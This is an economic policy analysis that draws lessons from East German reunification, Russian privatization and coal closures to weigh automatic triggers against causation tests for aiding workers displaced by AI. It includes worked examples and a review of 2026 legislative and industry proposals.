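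*From Reunification to Economic Integration* (Burda and Hunt, 2001) reports that employment in East Germany fell by 35 percent between 1989 and 1992. The share of working-age adults with a job dropped from 83 percent in 1990 to 65.2 percent in 1999, while in West Germany it stayed near 73 percent. That drop of almost 18 points is about twelve times the 1.5-point fall that Chinese imports caused in a typical American region. Part of the East German fall was a correction, because the communist state had guaranteed everyone a job.

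The transfers were also far larger than anything American regions received. *German Reunification* (Enenkel and Rösel, 2022) puts them at more than £2 trillion between 1990 and 2018, over a quarter of East Germany's output in that period. In 2003, a typical year, 45 percent went to pensions, unemployment benefits and other social payments. Another 21 percent went to state governments as grants, 13 percent to infrastructure and 9 percent to business support.

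Burda and Hunt cite an estimate that incomes rose for 81 percent of East Germans during the transition. Consumption per person rose from 43 percent of the western level in 1991 to 73 percent in 1998. Sinn (2002), in *Germany's Economic Unification. An Assessment After Ten Years*, says that real incomes had caught up with the west's, although productivity was only 59 percent of the western level. The consumption figures suggest his income claim is too favorable, but both accounts imply that people lived better than the region's own output would have allowed.

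Employment took much longer to recover. In 2018 unemployment still averaged 6.9 percent in the East, compared with 4.8 percent in the West, according to figures London cites.

### Why did people live longer?

In *Health Convergence Between East and West Germany*, Grigoriev and Pechholdová (2017) rebuilt the death records of both countries to make them comparable. The table shows how many years longer West Germans could expect to live than East Germans.

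| Year | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1.17 | 2.10 |
| 1990 | 3.39 | 2.77 |
| 2013 | 1.21 | 0.01 |

After NAFTA, each one-percentage-point fall in the employment rate raised American mortality by about 1.5 percent. At that rate, the East German job losses would have raised mortality by roughly 27 percent. Applying an American estimate to such a large shock is questionable, but East Germany had no lasting rise of that kind, so something must have offset any harm from the layoffs.

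The best case that the transfers protected communities comes from the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *Effect of the fall of the Berlin Wall* (2014). Spending on pensions and public health insurance rose from about €2,100 to €5,100 per person a year by 2000, and each extra euro was associated with about three more hours of life expectancy. Taken at face value, this estimate implies that the extra €3,000 would explain about one year of the nearly four-year total gain. A euro of health spending had 2.5 times the effect of a euro of pension spending.

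This is better evidence for hospitals and pensions than for support after a layoff, because the institute studied only people over 65, few of whom had a job to lose. Their health also improved because East Germans began to eat more fruit and vegetables once shops stocked them, and deaths from stroke had been falling since the 1980s. Grigoriev and Pechholdová think it is hardly feasible to work out how much each cause contributed.

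Men of working age did worse. Male life expectancy fell by 0.9 years between 1989 and 1990, and men under 40 accounted for about half of the drop. *The Mortality Crisis in East Germany* (1998) mentions studies in which death rates rose by up to 30 percent in some male age groups between 1989 and 1991. Alcohol-related deaths increased, but suicides did not. Road deaths also increased, partly because many people were driving cars for the first time.

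Layoffs don't explain most of that first-year drop, since the Treuhand began work only in July 1990. But the gap among men never closed, and by 2013 it was slightly wider than in 1980, mainly because of deaths between ages 45 and 59.

London concludes from East Germany that a safety net can prevent a mortality crisis. The evidence is consistent with that conclusion but can't establish it, because every part of East Germany received the transfers. No similar region lost its jobs and got a new government, open borders and western medicine without also receiving transfers. West Germany is a poor comparison because it went through none of those changes.

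### The collapse in births

Births in East Germany fell by 60 percent. The fertility rate dropped to 0.8, according to Goldstein and Kreyenfeld (2010) in *East Germany Overtakes West Germany*. This rate is the number of children a woman would have if a given year's birth rates lasted all her life. By 2008 it had recovered to about 1.4 and passed the western rate.

Births began to fall almost exactly nine months after the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, before most of the layoffs. People may have foreseen trouble, but many were also starting to follow the western habit of having children later. East German women had their first child at about 22, and West German women at about 27. Delay lowers the fertility rate even if nobody ends up with fewer children:

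Fertility rate in a given year ≈ children per woman over her lifetime × (1 − yearly rise in the average age at birth)

Suppose women eventually have 1.6 children each, but the average age at birth rises by half a year every year. The fertility rate is then 1.6 × 0.5, or 0.8, as long as the age keeps rising. Researchers have found that some of the East German decline was a real loss of births, so delay explains only part of it.

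Job losses affected who had children. Liepmann (2018), in *The Impact of a Negative Labor Demand Shock On Fertility*, followed East German women for 17 years, including those who moved west. She compared women by the industry they had worked in under communism, when nobody could have chosen a job for its prospects in a market economy. By 1993, employment had fallen by more than 80 percent in textiles and clothing and by 41 percent in chemicals. Births dropped in every group, but women from the harder-hit industries had relatively more children. Liepmann suggests that women with good jobs were afraid to risk them by taking time off. In American regions, births rose where Chinese imports replaced women's jobs.

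A low birth rate is therefore a poor measure of whether the transfers worked, because more generous unemployment benefits would not have reassured a woman who feared losing her job if she had a baby.

### Money did not restore trust

Life satisfaction in East Germany dropped sharply after 1990. By 1999 it had recovered to slightly below its level just before unification, even though household incomes had risen, according to research by Richard Easterlin and Anke Plagnol that London cites. Conradi and Hetschko point to estimates that unemployment itself lowers life satisfaction about ten times as much as the lost income does. If so, even a benefit that replaced all of a worker's pay would leave most of the unhappiness in place.

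Unemployment in East Germany may also have affected the next generation. Population Europe describes a study in which East German women had worse mental health than West German women, especially if a parent had been unemployed after reunification. The study found no such difference among men, and no difference in physical health for either sex.

The clearest evidence on trust comes from *Trust we lost* (Kellermann 2022), which compares East Germans laid off between July 1990 and December 1994 with those who kept their jobs. Those laid off were 7 percentage points less likely to say that people can generally be trusted. They were also about 3 points less likely to take a strong interest in politics and 3 points more likely to support no party, though these two results are less certain. The comparison controls for current earnings and employment, so present hardship does not explain the difference.

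The survey asked about trust only four times, and the effect was clear in 2003 and 2008 but not in 2013 or 2018, so it lasted more than a decade but perhaps not 30 years. Kellermann also had no record of how trusting these people were before 1990. West Germans who lost jobs in the same period did not turn away from politics in the same way, which suggests that the Treuhand's role mattered as well as the job loss itself.

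*Privatizations Spark Socialist Backlash* (Hager, Hennicke and colleagues, 2022) supports that reading. The renamed communist party gained about 1.5 percentage points more between 1990 and 1994 in municipalities where the Treuhand sold firms. This extra gain was no larger where privatization had eliminated more jobs, and it did not appear where East German managers bought the firm. Hager and colleagues think voters resented westerners taking over local companies.

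Kellermann did find more votes for the radical left in places that lost more jobs, so the two studies differ on how much layoffs mattered to voters. In both, the early protest vote went left. Kellermann also found slightly less support for the radical right in places that lost more jobs, which makes it hard to trace the far right's current strength in the East directly to the layoffs.

### Russian towns with one employer

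Russia went through a similar collapse with much weaker public support, and had an estimated 4 million extra premature deaths between 1990 and 1995. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) compared 20 towns that each depended on one large employer. The state sold at least 90 percent of the company within two years in ten of the towns, and less than half in any two years in the other ten. The two groups had similar incomes, health care and death rates beforehand.

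Interviewers asked residents about the lives and deaths of their parents, siblings and husbands. Between 1992 and 1998, 10.6 percent of the men in the fast-privatizing towns died, compared with 9.3 percent in the other towns. After adjustments, mortality among working-age men was 13 to 21 percent higher in the fast-privatizing towns. There was no such gap from 1985 to 1991. Estimated mortality among women was also higher in the fast-privatizing towns, but most of the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance.

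These companies had provided housing, clinics, day care and holidays as well as wages. Many ended these benefits after privatization, and local governments could not afford to take them over. Azarova and colleagues suggest that losing the benefits, and the stress and drinking that followed, may have caused deaths. They could not test this because they had no figures on benefits in each town.

The Russian study compares fast with slow privatization rather than strong with weak support, so it doesn't show that transfers explain the difference between these deaths and the German gains. It also doesn't isolate the effect of job loss, since 13 percent of men in both groups of towns were out of work in the 1990s. The results support gradual change, and keeping services running when an employer withdraws, more than they support any particular level of benefits.

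### Unemployment insurance and health

A fairer test compares laid-off workers who qualify for benefits with nearly identical workers who do not. Amorim and co-authors (2024) did this in Brazil, using employment records linked to hospital and death records. They found that men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs were more likely to go to the hospital or die. They then compared workers on either side of an eligibility cutoff for unemployment insurance and found that access to the payments offset part of this harm.

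The workers lived under the same government and used the same hospitals, so this comparison avoids the problems with the East German one. The American robot study had a similar result, with fewer deaths from automation in states with more generous unemployment insurance and Medicaid. But Brazil's payments last only a few months, so the Brazilian result can't show whether years of support would protect people whose occupation has disappeared. It also covers only the workers themselves, while about half of the extra deaths after NAFTA were among people over 65.

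### What does it cost to create a job?

A subsidy creates a job only if the employer would not have created it anyway:

Cost per job created = subsidy per job ÷ share of subsidized jobs that would not otherwise exist

In a 2018 review, the economist Timothy Bartik concluded that typical American business incentives change the decisions of between 2 and 25 percent of the firms that receive them. The other firms would have made the same decision without the money, so an incentive can cost far more per job created than per job promised. If a state pays $20,000 for each promised job, each job created costs $80,000 if the incentive changes one decision in four, and $1 million if it changes one in fifty.

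By a rough estimate, the cost per job was also high in East Germany. If business support always took 9 percent of the transfers, it came to about £180 billion. The region had around 1 million industrial jobs left in the early 2000s. Even if all of them depended on the subsidies, the cost would be £180,000 per job over 28 years, or about £6,400 a year. If half would have survived anyway, the cost per job saved would double. The true cost would be lower to the extent that some of the money went to other kinds of business.

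The type of subsidy may have made matters worse. Most of the business support paid for buildings and machines, and Sinn calculates that investment incentives pushed the cost of capital below zero. Grants for machines make it cheaper to do without workers. Direct wage subsidies, which make hiring cheaper, were never an important part of the program. East German industry now uses more capital per worker than western industry, but Enenkel and Rösel report that productivity and pay are still a fifth lower.

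East German wages rose from about a third of the western level in 1990 to roughly three-quarters by 1996. Burda and Hunt argue that this helped keep people from moving west but also kept unemployment high. Even so, a net 1.7 million people, about one in ten, left the region between 1989 and 2019.

Business support also favored small industrial towns, because the communist government had put many of the factories there. Enenkel and Rösel call this a mistake, since the best prospects for growth were in services in the larger cities. For someone who wanted to stay in a small town, though, a job in Leipzig was not an equal replacement. Whether the policy failed depends partly on whether its purpose was to raise output or to keep those towns going.

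Support for public services worked better than support for businesses. Eastern German roads, schools and hospitals caught up with western ones, whereas American regions hit by Chinese imports had to cut local spending. But the transfers have no obvious end, and decades after reunification some eastern states still depended on them for more than 30 percent of their budgets, according to Economics Observatory's *Germany's reunification*.

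In 2018, Benjamin Austin, Edward Glaeser and Lawrence Summers proposed that the US government subsidize employment more heavily in places where many adults are out of work. They found that extra demand for labor raises employment more in those places than elsewhere, so the same money should put more people to work there. This is a good reason to try wage subsidies in those places, but the evidence comes from how regions responded to ordinary changes in demand rather than from a trial of the subsidy.

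### Slow and fast closures in coal regions

The Ruhr, West Germany's main coal and steel region, lost its mines over about 60 years, with the last closing in 2018. Governments subsidized coal during the closures and built new universities, beginning with Bochum in 1965. Britain closed most of its remaining pits in the decade after the 1984–85 miners' strike.

The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, judges that the Rhine-Ruhr area has fared better than similar British regions. This is consistent with the argument for closing mines gradually and investing steadily. But the Rhine-Ruhr area includes Düsseldorf and Cologne, which had large service economies, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the same policies would work in an isolated mining town. Paying to keep pits open also delays job losses but doesn't replace the jobs.

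In the British coalfields, benefits replaced some of the lost income but did not restore work. Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill found in 1996 that recorded unemployment had barely risen after the closures of the 1980s because many men had left the labor force, often as long-term sick. Disability payments grew similarly in American regions exposed to Chinese imports.

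## How could warning signs start aid for workers and places?

An automatic trigger would probably start aid for AI job losses sooner than a rule requiring proof that AI caused them. But existing triggers depend on unemployment, which was still about 4 percent in November 2026, after hiring of young office workers had fallen. A trigger based on local employment rates could detect more of the damage, though some aid would go to places that did not need it.

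Under a causation test, aid starts only after someone shows that workers lost their jobs to a particular cause. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) used such a test for jobs lost to trade. Equitable Growth notes that governments have also tried to help workers displaced by other specific causes, such as coal miners and loggers affected by environmental rules. Under an automatic trigger, aid starts when a published statistic crosses a set threshold, whatever the cause.

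### Delays and mistakes

A Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) investigation began only when someone filed a petition, and it usually took 60 days. Borderline decisions depended partly on which investigator made them. The eligibility test also excluded people whom a closure hurt indirectly, such as a shopkeeper who lost customers.

The main automatic trigger in the United States belongs to the Extended Benefits program, which dates from 1970. Under its basic rule, a state's unemployed workers get 13 more weeks of benefits when the state's insured unemployment rate is at least 5 percent and at least 20 percent higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. This rate is the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming it. States can adopt additional triggers.

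The second condition works badly for lasting job losses. Suppose a state's insured rate rises from 3 to 5.5 percent and stays there. Workers get the extra weeks of benefits in the first year and the second, when the average of the previous two years is 4.25 percent. In the third year that average is 5.5 percent, so the extra weeks stop even though the rate has not fallen.

Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) says that these triggers can fire "late and unevenly" and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Relying on Congress is also risky. Senator Bennet (2024) says that expanded benefits lapsed after the Great Recession while unemployment was nearly 10 percent. Payments can be late even after a prompt decision, because many states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems. These states took months to deliver emergency benefits during the pandemic.

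Senator Bennet (2025) set out a faster trigger. A state would get 13 extra weeks if any of these conditions held:

- The state or national unemployment rate averaged at least 5.5 percent over three months.
- The national three-month average was at least 0.5 points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months.
- The insured unemployment rate was at least 5 percent.

This would work well in a sudden recession but could miss a slow decline. In a national labor force of roughly 170 million, a half-point rise in the unemployment rate means about 850,000 more unemployed people within a year or so. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, but over more than three years. Even if all those people had stayed unemployed, the loss would have been too small and too slow to meet the second condition.

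### Why is AI's role so hard to prove?

Imports pass through customs, so TAA investigators could compare a factory's falling sales with rising imports of the same product. There is no comparable record of the work AI does inside a company, and companies often adopt AI through many small changes.

Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims clerks. Over three years it adopts several AI tools that together cut the work per claim by 12 percent. It also loses customers, and the number of claims falls by 10 percent. It now needs 100 × 0.88 × 0.90, or about 79 clerks. The insurer doesn't replace twelve clerks who resign, and then lays off nine more.

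AI accounts for roughly half of the 21 lost jobs, but nobody can identify which ones. If the law covers layoffs to which AI contributed, all nine clerks could qualify. If it requires AI to be the main cause, the insurer could argue that losing customers would have eliminated ten jobs anyway, and perhaps none would qualify. The people who might have filled the 12 vacancies get nothing under either rule, because no employer laid them off.

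Employers' explanations for layoffs are already unreliable, and tying aid to them would give companies new reasons to blame AI or avoid mentioning it. More companies would blame AI if doing so brought federal money to their former employees at no cost to the company, but fewer would if it also brought a tax or penalty.

A case in China shows how a penalty could work. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes an arbitrator's ruling, publicized by Beijing's labor bureau, that employers may not dismiss people just because AI can do their jobs. Employers there now have a good reason to give a different explanation for such dismissals.

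### A local trigger, worked through

Cedar is an invented area of 400,000 people with many insurance jobs. Officials compare its employment rate at ages 25 to 54 with the rate in a fixed group of similar areas. They measure both from a base, the average of the three years before the trigger began:

Relative change = (Cedar's rate now − Cedar's base) − (similar areas' rate now − their base)

| Year | Cedar | Similar areas | Relative change |
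|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 81.0% | 80.0% | – |
| 1 | 80.6% | 80.1% | −0.5 points |
| 2 | 79.3% | 79.6% | −1.3 points |
| 3 | 78.4% | 79.7% | −2.3 points |
| 4 | 78.0% | 80.0% | −3.0 points |

If aid starts at a relative fall of 2 points, Cedar qualifies on its figures for year 3. The Census Bureau publishes those figures about nine months after the year ends, so the money arrives late in year 4 at the earliest. With a 1-point threshold it would arrive a year sooner, and with a 3-point threshold a year later. Because the base is fixed, several years of low employment would not by themselves end Cedar's aid.

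The local rates come from a survey, so they contain random error. If 2,000 people aged 25 to 54 answer in Cedar each year and 80 percent of them have jobs, the standard error for one year is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.9 points

The three-year base has a smaller error of about 0.5 points. Combining it with the 0.9-point error gives √(0.9² + 0.5²), or about 1 point. In a smaller area with 400 respondents, the combined error would be about 2.3 points, which makes a 2-point line almost useless there.

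Suppose officials monitor 500 areas of Cedar's size. In 50 of them the employment rate has truly fallen by 2 points relative to similar areas, and in the other 450 it has not changed. The table shows the expected results in one year if the errors follow a bell curve.

| Fall needed to start aid | Affected areas aided | Affected areas missed | Unaffected areas aided | Share of aided areas truly affected |
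|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 42 | 8 | 71 | 37% |
| 1.5 points | 35 | 15 | 30 | 53% |
| 2 points | 25 | 25 | 10 | 71% |
| 3 points | 8 | 42 | 1 | 93% |

Lowering the threshold for aid from a 2-point fall to a 1-point fall would reach 17 more affected areas but also send aid to 61 more unaffected ones, or about 3.6 unaffected areas for each additional affected one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the aid costs and how much harm a year's delay does. Officials could use both thresholds, with a 1-point fall starting an inexpensive step such as a check of local payroll records and a 2-point fall releasing the money.

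Aid could also be proportional to the fall in employment. Cedar has about 160,000 people aged 25 to 54, so a 2.3-point fall means about 3,700 fewer people with jobs. At $5,000 for each of them, the area would get about $18 million, which could go to its schools and other services. Proportional aid avoids a sudden jump in aid at the cutoff, but survey error alone would give an unaffected area about $3 million in an average year.

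A bigger problem is that AI may also reduce employment in the comparison areas. If employment fell 3 points in Cedar and 2.5 points in the others, the relative fall would be only half a point, so a local trigger would need a national one alongside it.

Officials also need a rule for stopping aid. Cedar's employment rate could recover because jobless residents moved away or newcomers took new jobs, as happened in some regions after the China shock. Ending help for displaced workers then would be a mistake, so local grants could stop when the rate recovers while individual benefits continue.

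### What lawmakers and AI companies propose

The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senator Ron Wyden released in draft on October 23, 2026, combines both methods. Its unemployment benefits would not depend on why a worker lost a job, and they could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 percent, instead of the usual maximum of 26 (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The longest benefits could come late, because in the Great Recession national unemployment did not pass 8.5 percent until March 2009, 15 months after the recession began.

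The bill's Transition Wages program would also support people while they retrain only if AI had displaced them, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Someone would therefore have to decide whether AI had displaced each of the insurer's nine clerks.

Well-paid workers would still lose much of their income under the draft text of the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026). It sets weekly benefits at 75 percent or more of a worker's weekly pay in their best recent quarter, up to a state maximum of at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. If that average were $1,500 and the state chose the lowest maximum allowed, an analyst earning $90,000 a year would get $1,000 a week, or 58 percent of their old pay. States would have until 2028 to adopt the new rules. In October, Blake judged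 that the bill might be unlikely to pass because Democrats lacked a Senate majority.

Many of the other bills in Congress focus on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026), although the evidence on retraining is mixed. Two bills would raise money from the industry. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would create a trust fund paid for by large AI companies (Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, *Supporting Workers in an AI World*, 2026) to support workers and communities (Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). The second bill's tax on AI use would pay for work in construction, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026).

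OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, from April 2026, proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI passes set thresholds. Quartz reported that the aid would wind down as the labor market recovered. This approach would avoid investigating every layoff, but it would require measuring how much disruption AI had caused. In the Stanford payroll data, the gap in young workers' employment growth ranges from 8 to 17.9 points depending on what researchers adjust for, so a 10-point threshold would trigger aid under one method but not another.

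Anthropic avoids this problem by using the overall unemployment rate as its main trigger. It favors wage insurance and training grants when the rate is about 5 percent, and longer unemployment benefits that start automatically in every state when it is about 10 percent. If unemployment passed historical peaks, Anthropic would consider long-term income support and new taxes. This plan could miss lasting regional damage, which can occur while national unemployment is low. The rate was below 5 percent for most of 2007, after Chinese imports had eliminated many factory jobs. Anthropic also recommends tracking wages, underemployment and the share of people in the labor force, but it doesn't set levels at which these would start aid.

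Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the speed and scale of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. That fits the evidence on delays, since a trigger can release money quickly only if Congress has already enacted it and states can make the payments.

China is trying to slow job losses directly. On October 23, 2026, its State Council asked local governments to be prudent about how widely, intensively and quickly labor-intensive industries adopt AI. Farquharson (2026) writes in *China's AI Jobs Problem* that such a clear request from an authoritative body is new, though the government still strongly supports AI adoption. The guidance leaves much to local officials, and companies facing weak demand have strong reasons to cut costs. Slower adoption may allow time for retraining, but many Chinese economists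 doubt that the country has the money to retrain people broadly or expand social security. Anthropic would also support limits on the pace of displacement, but only if unemployment were around 10 percent and the limits applied to every firm.

### Should the cause matter?

The best argument for giving aid regardless of why someone lost a job is that nobody knows which workers AI will displace. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* gives the example of radiologists, for whom Congress might have created a special subsidy they turned out not to need. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also favors stronger support for people who lose a job for any reason. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to OpenAI's mention of aid for "industry-specific displacement" because it resembles TAA's restrictive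 rules. Another argument is that two clerks who lose the same pay on the same day have much the same need, even if AI replaced only one of them.

The main argument against aiding everyone who loses a job, rather than only those displaced by AI, is cost. Employers lay off or discharge about 20 million American workers a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If Digital Planet's median forecast of 9.3 million AI job losses came true over five years, AI would add about 1.9 million a year. Giving $10,000 to each worker displaced by AI would cost about $19 billion a year, compared with about $220 billion for everyone who lost a job. Much of the larger sum would go to people who would soon have found similar work anyway.

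A program can limit that cost without determining whether AI caused the job loss. Extended unemployment benefits go only to people who are still out of work after months of searching, and wage insurance goes only to those whose new job pays less than their old one. Eligibility for both depends directly on the harm. Longer benefits could discourage people from looking for work, but Anthropic cites research that found little such effect during the Great Recession and the pandemic. The effect could be larger in a slow, local decline, when jobs are easier to find elsewhere.

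The cause of a job loss still matters for choosing the right help. A clerk laid off in a slump may return to the same work, while one replaced by software may need a new occupation. But a career adviser can judge that by checking whether employers are still hiring clerks, without investigating one company's motives. Congress could also tax AI companies and spend the money on anyone who met the same test of need, without proving that AI caused each worker's job loss.

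Aid that ignores the cause of job loss would still miss some people if it required a recent job. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* warns that millions of workers who may be affected by AI cannot get unemployment benefits under current rules. Wyden's bill would add a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the regular system, including gig workers. Anthropic proposes that, at around 10 percent unemployment, monthly payments go to new entrants who cannot find work after a documented search, including young graduates who have never had a job.
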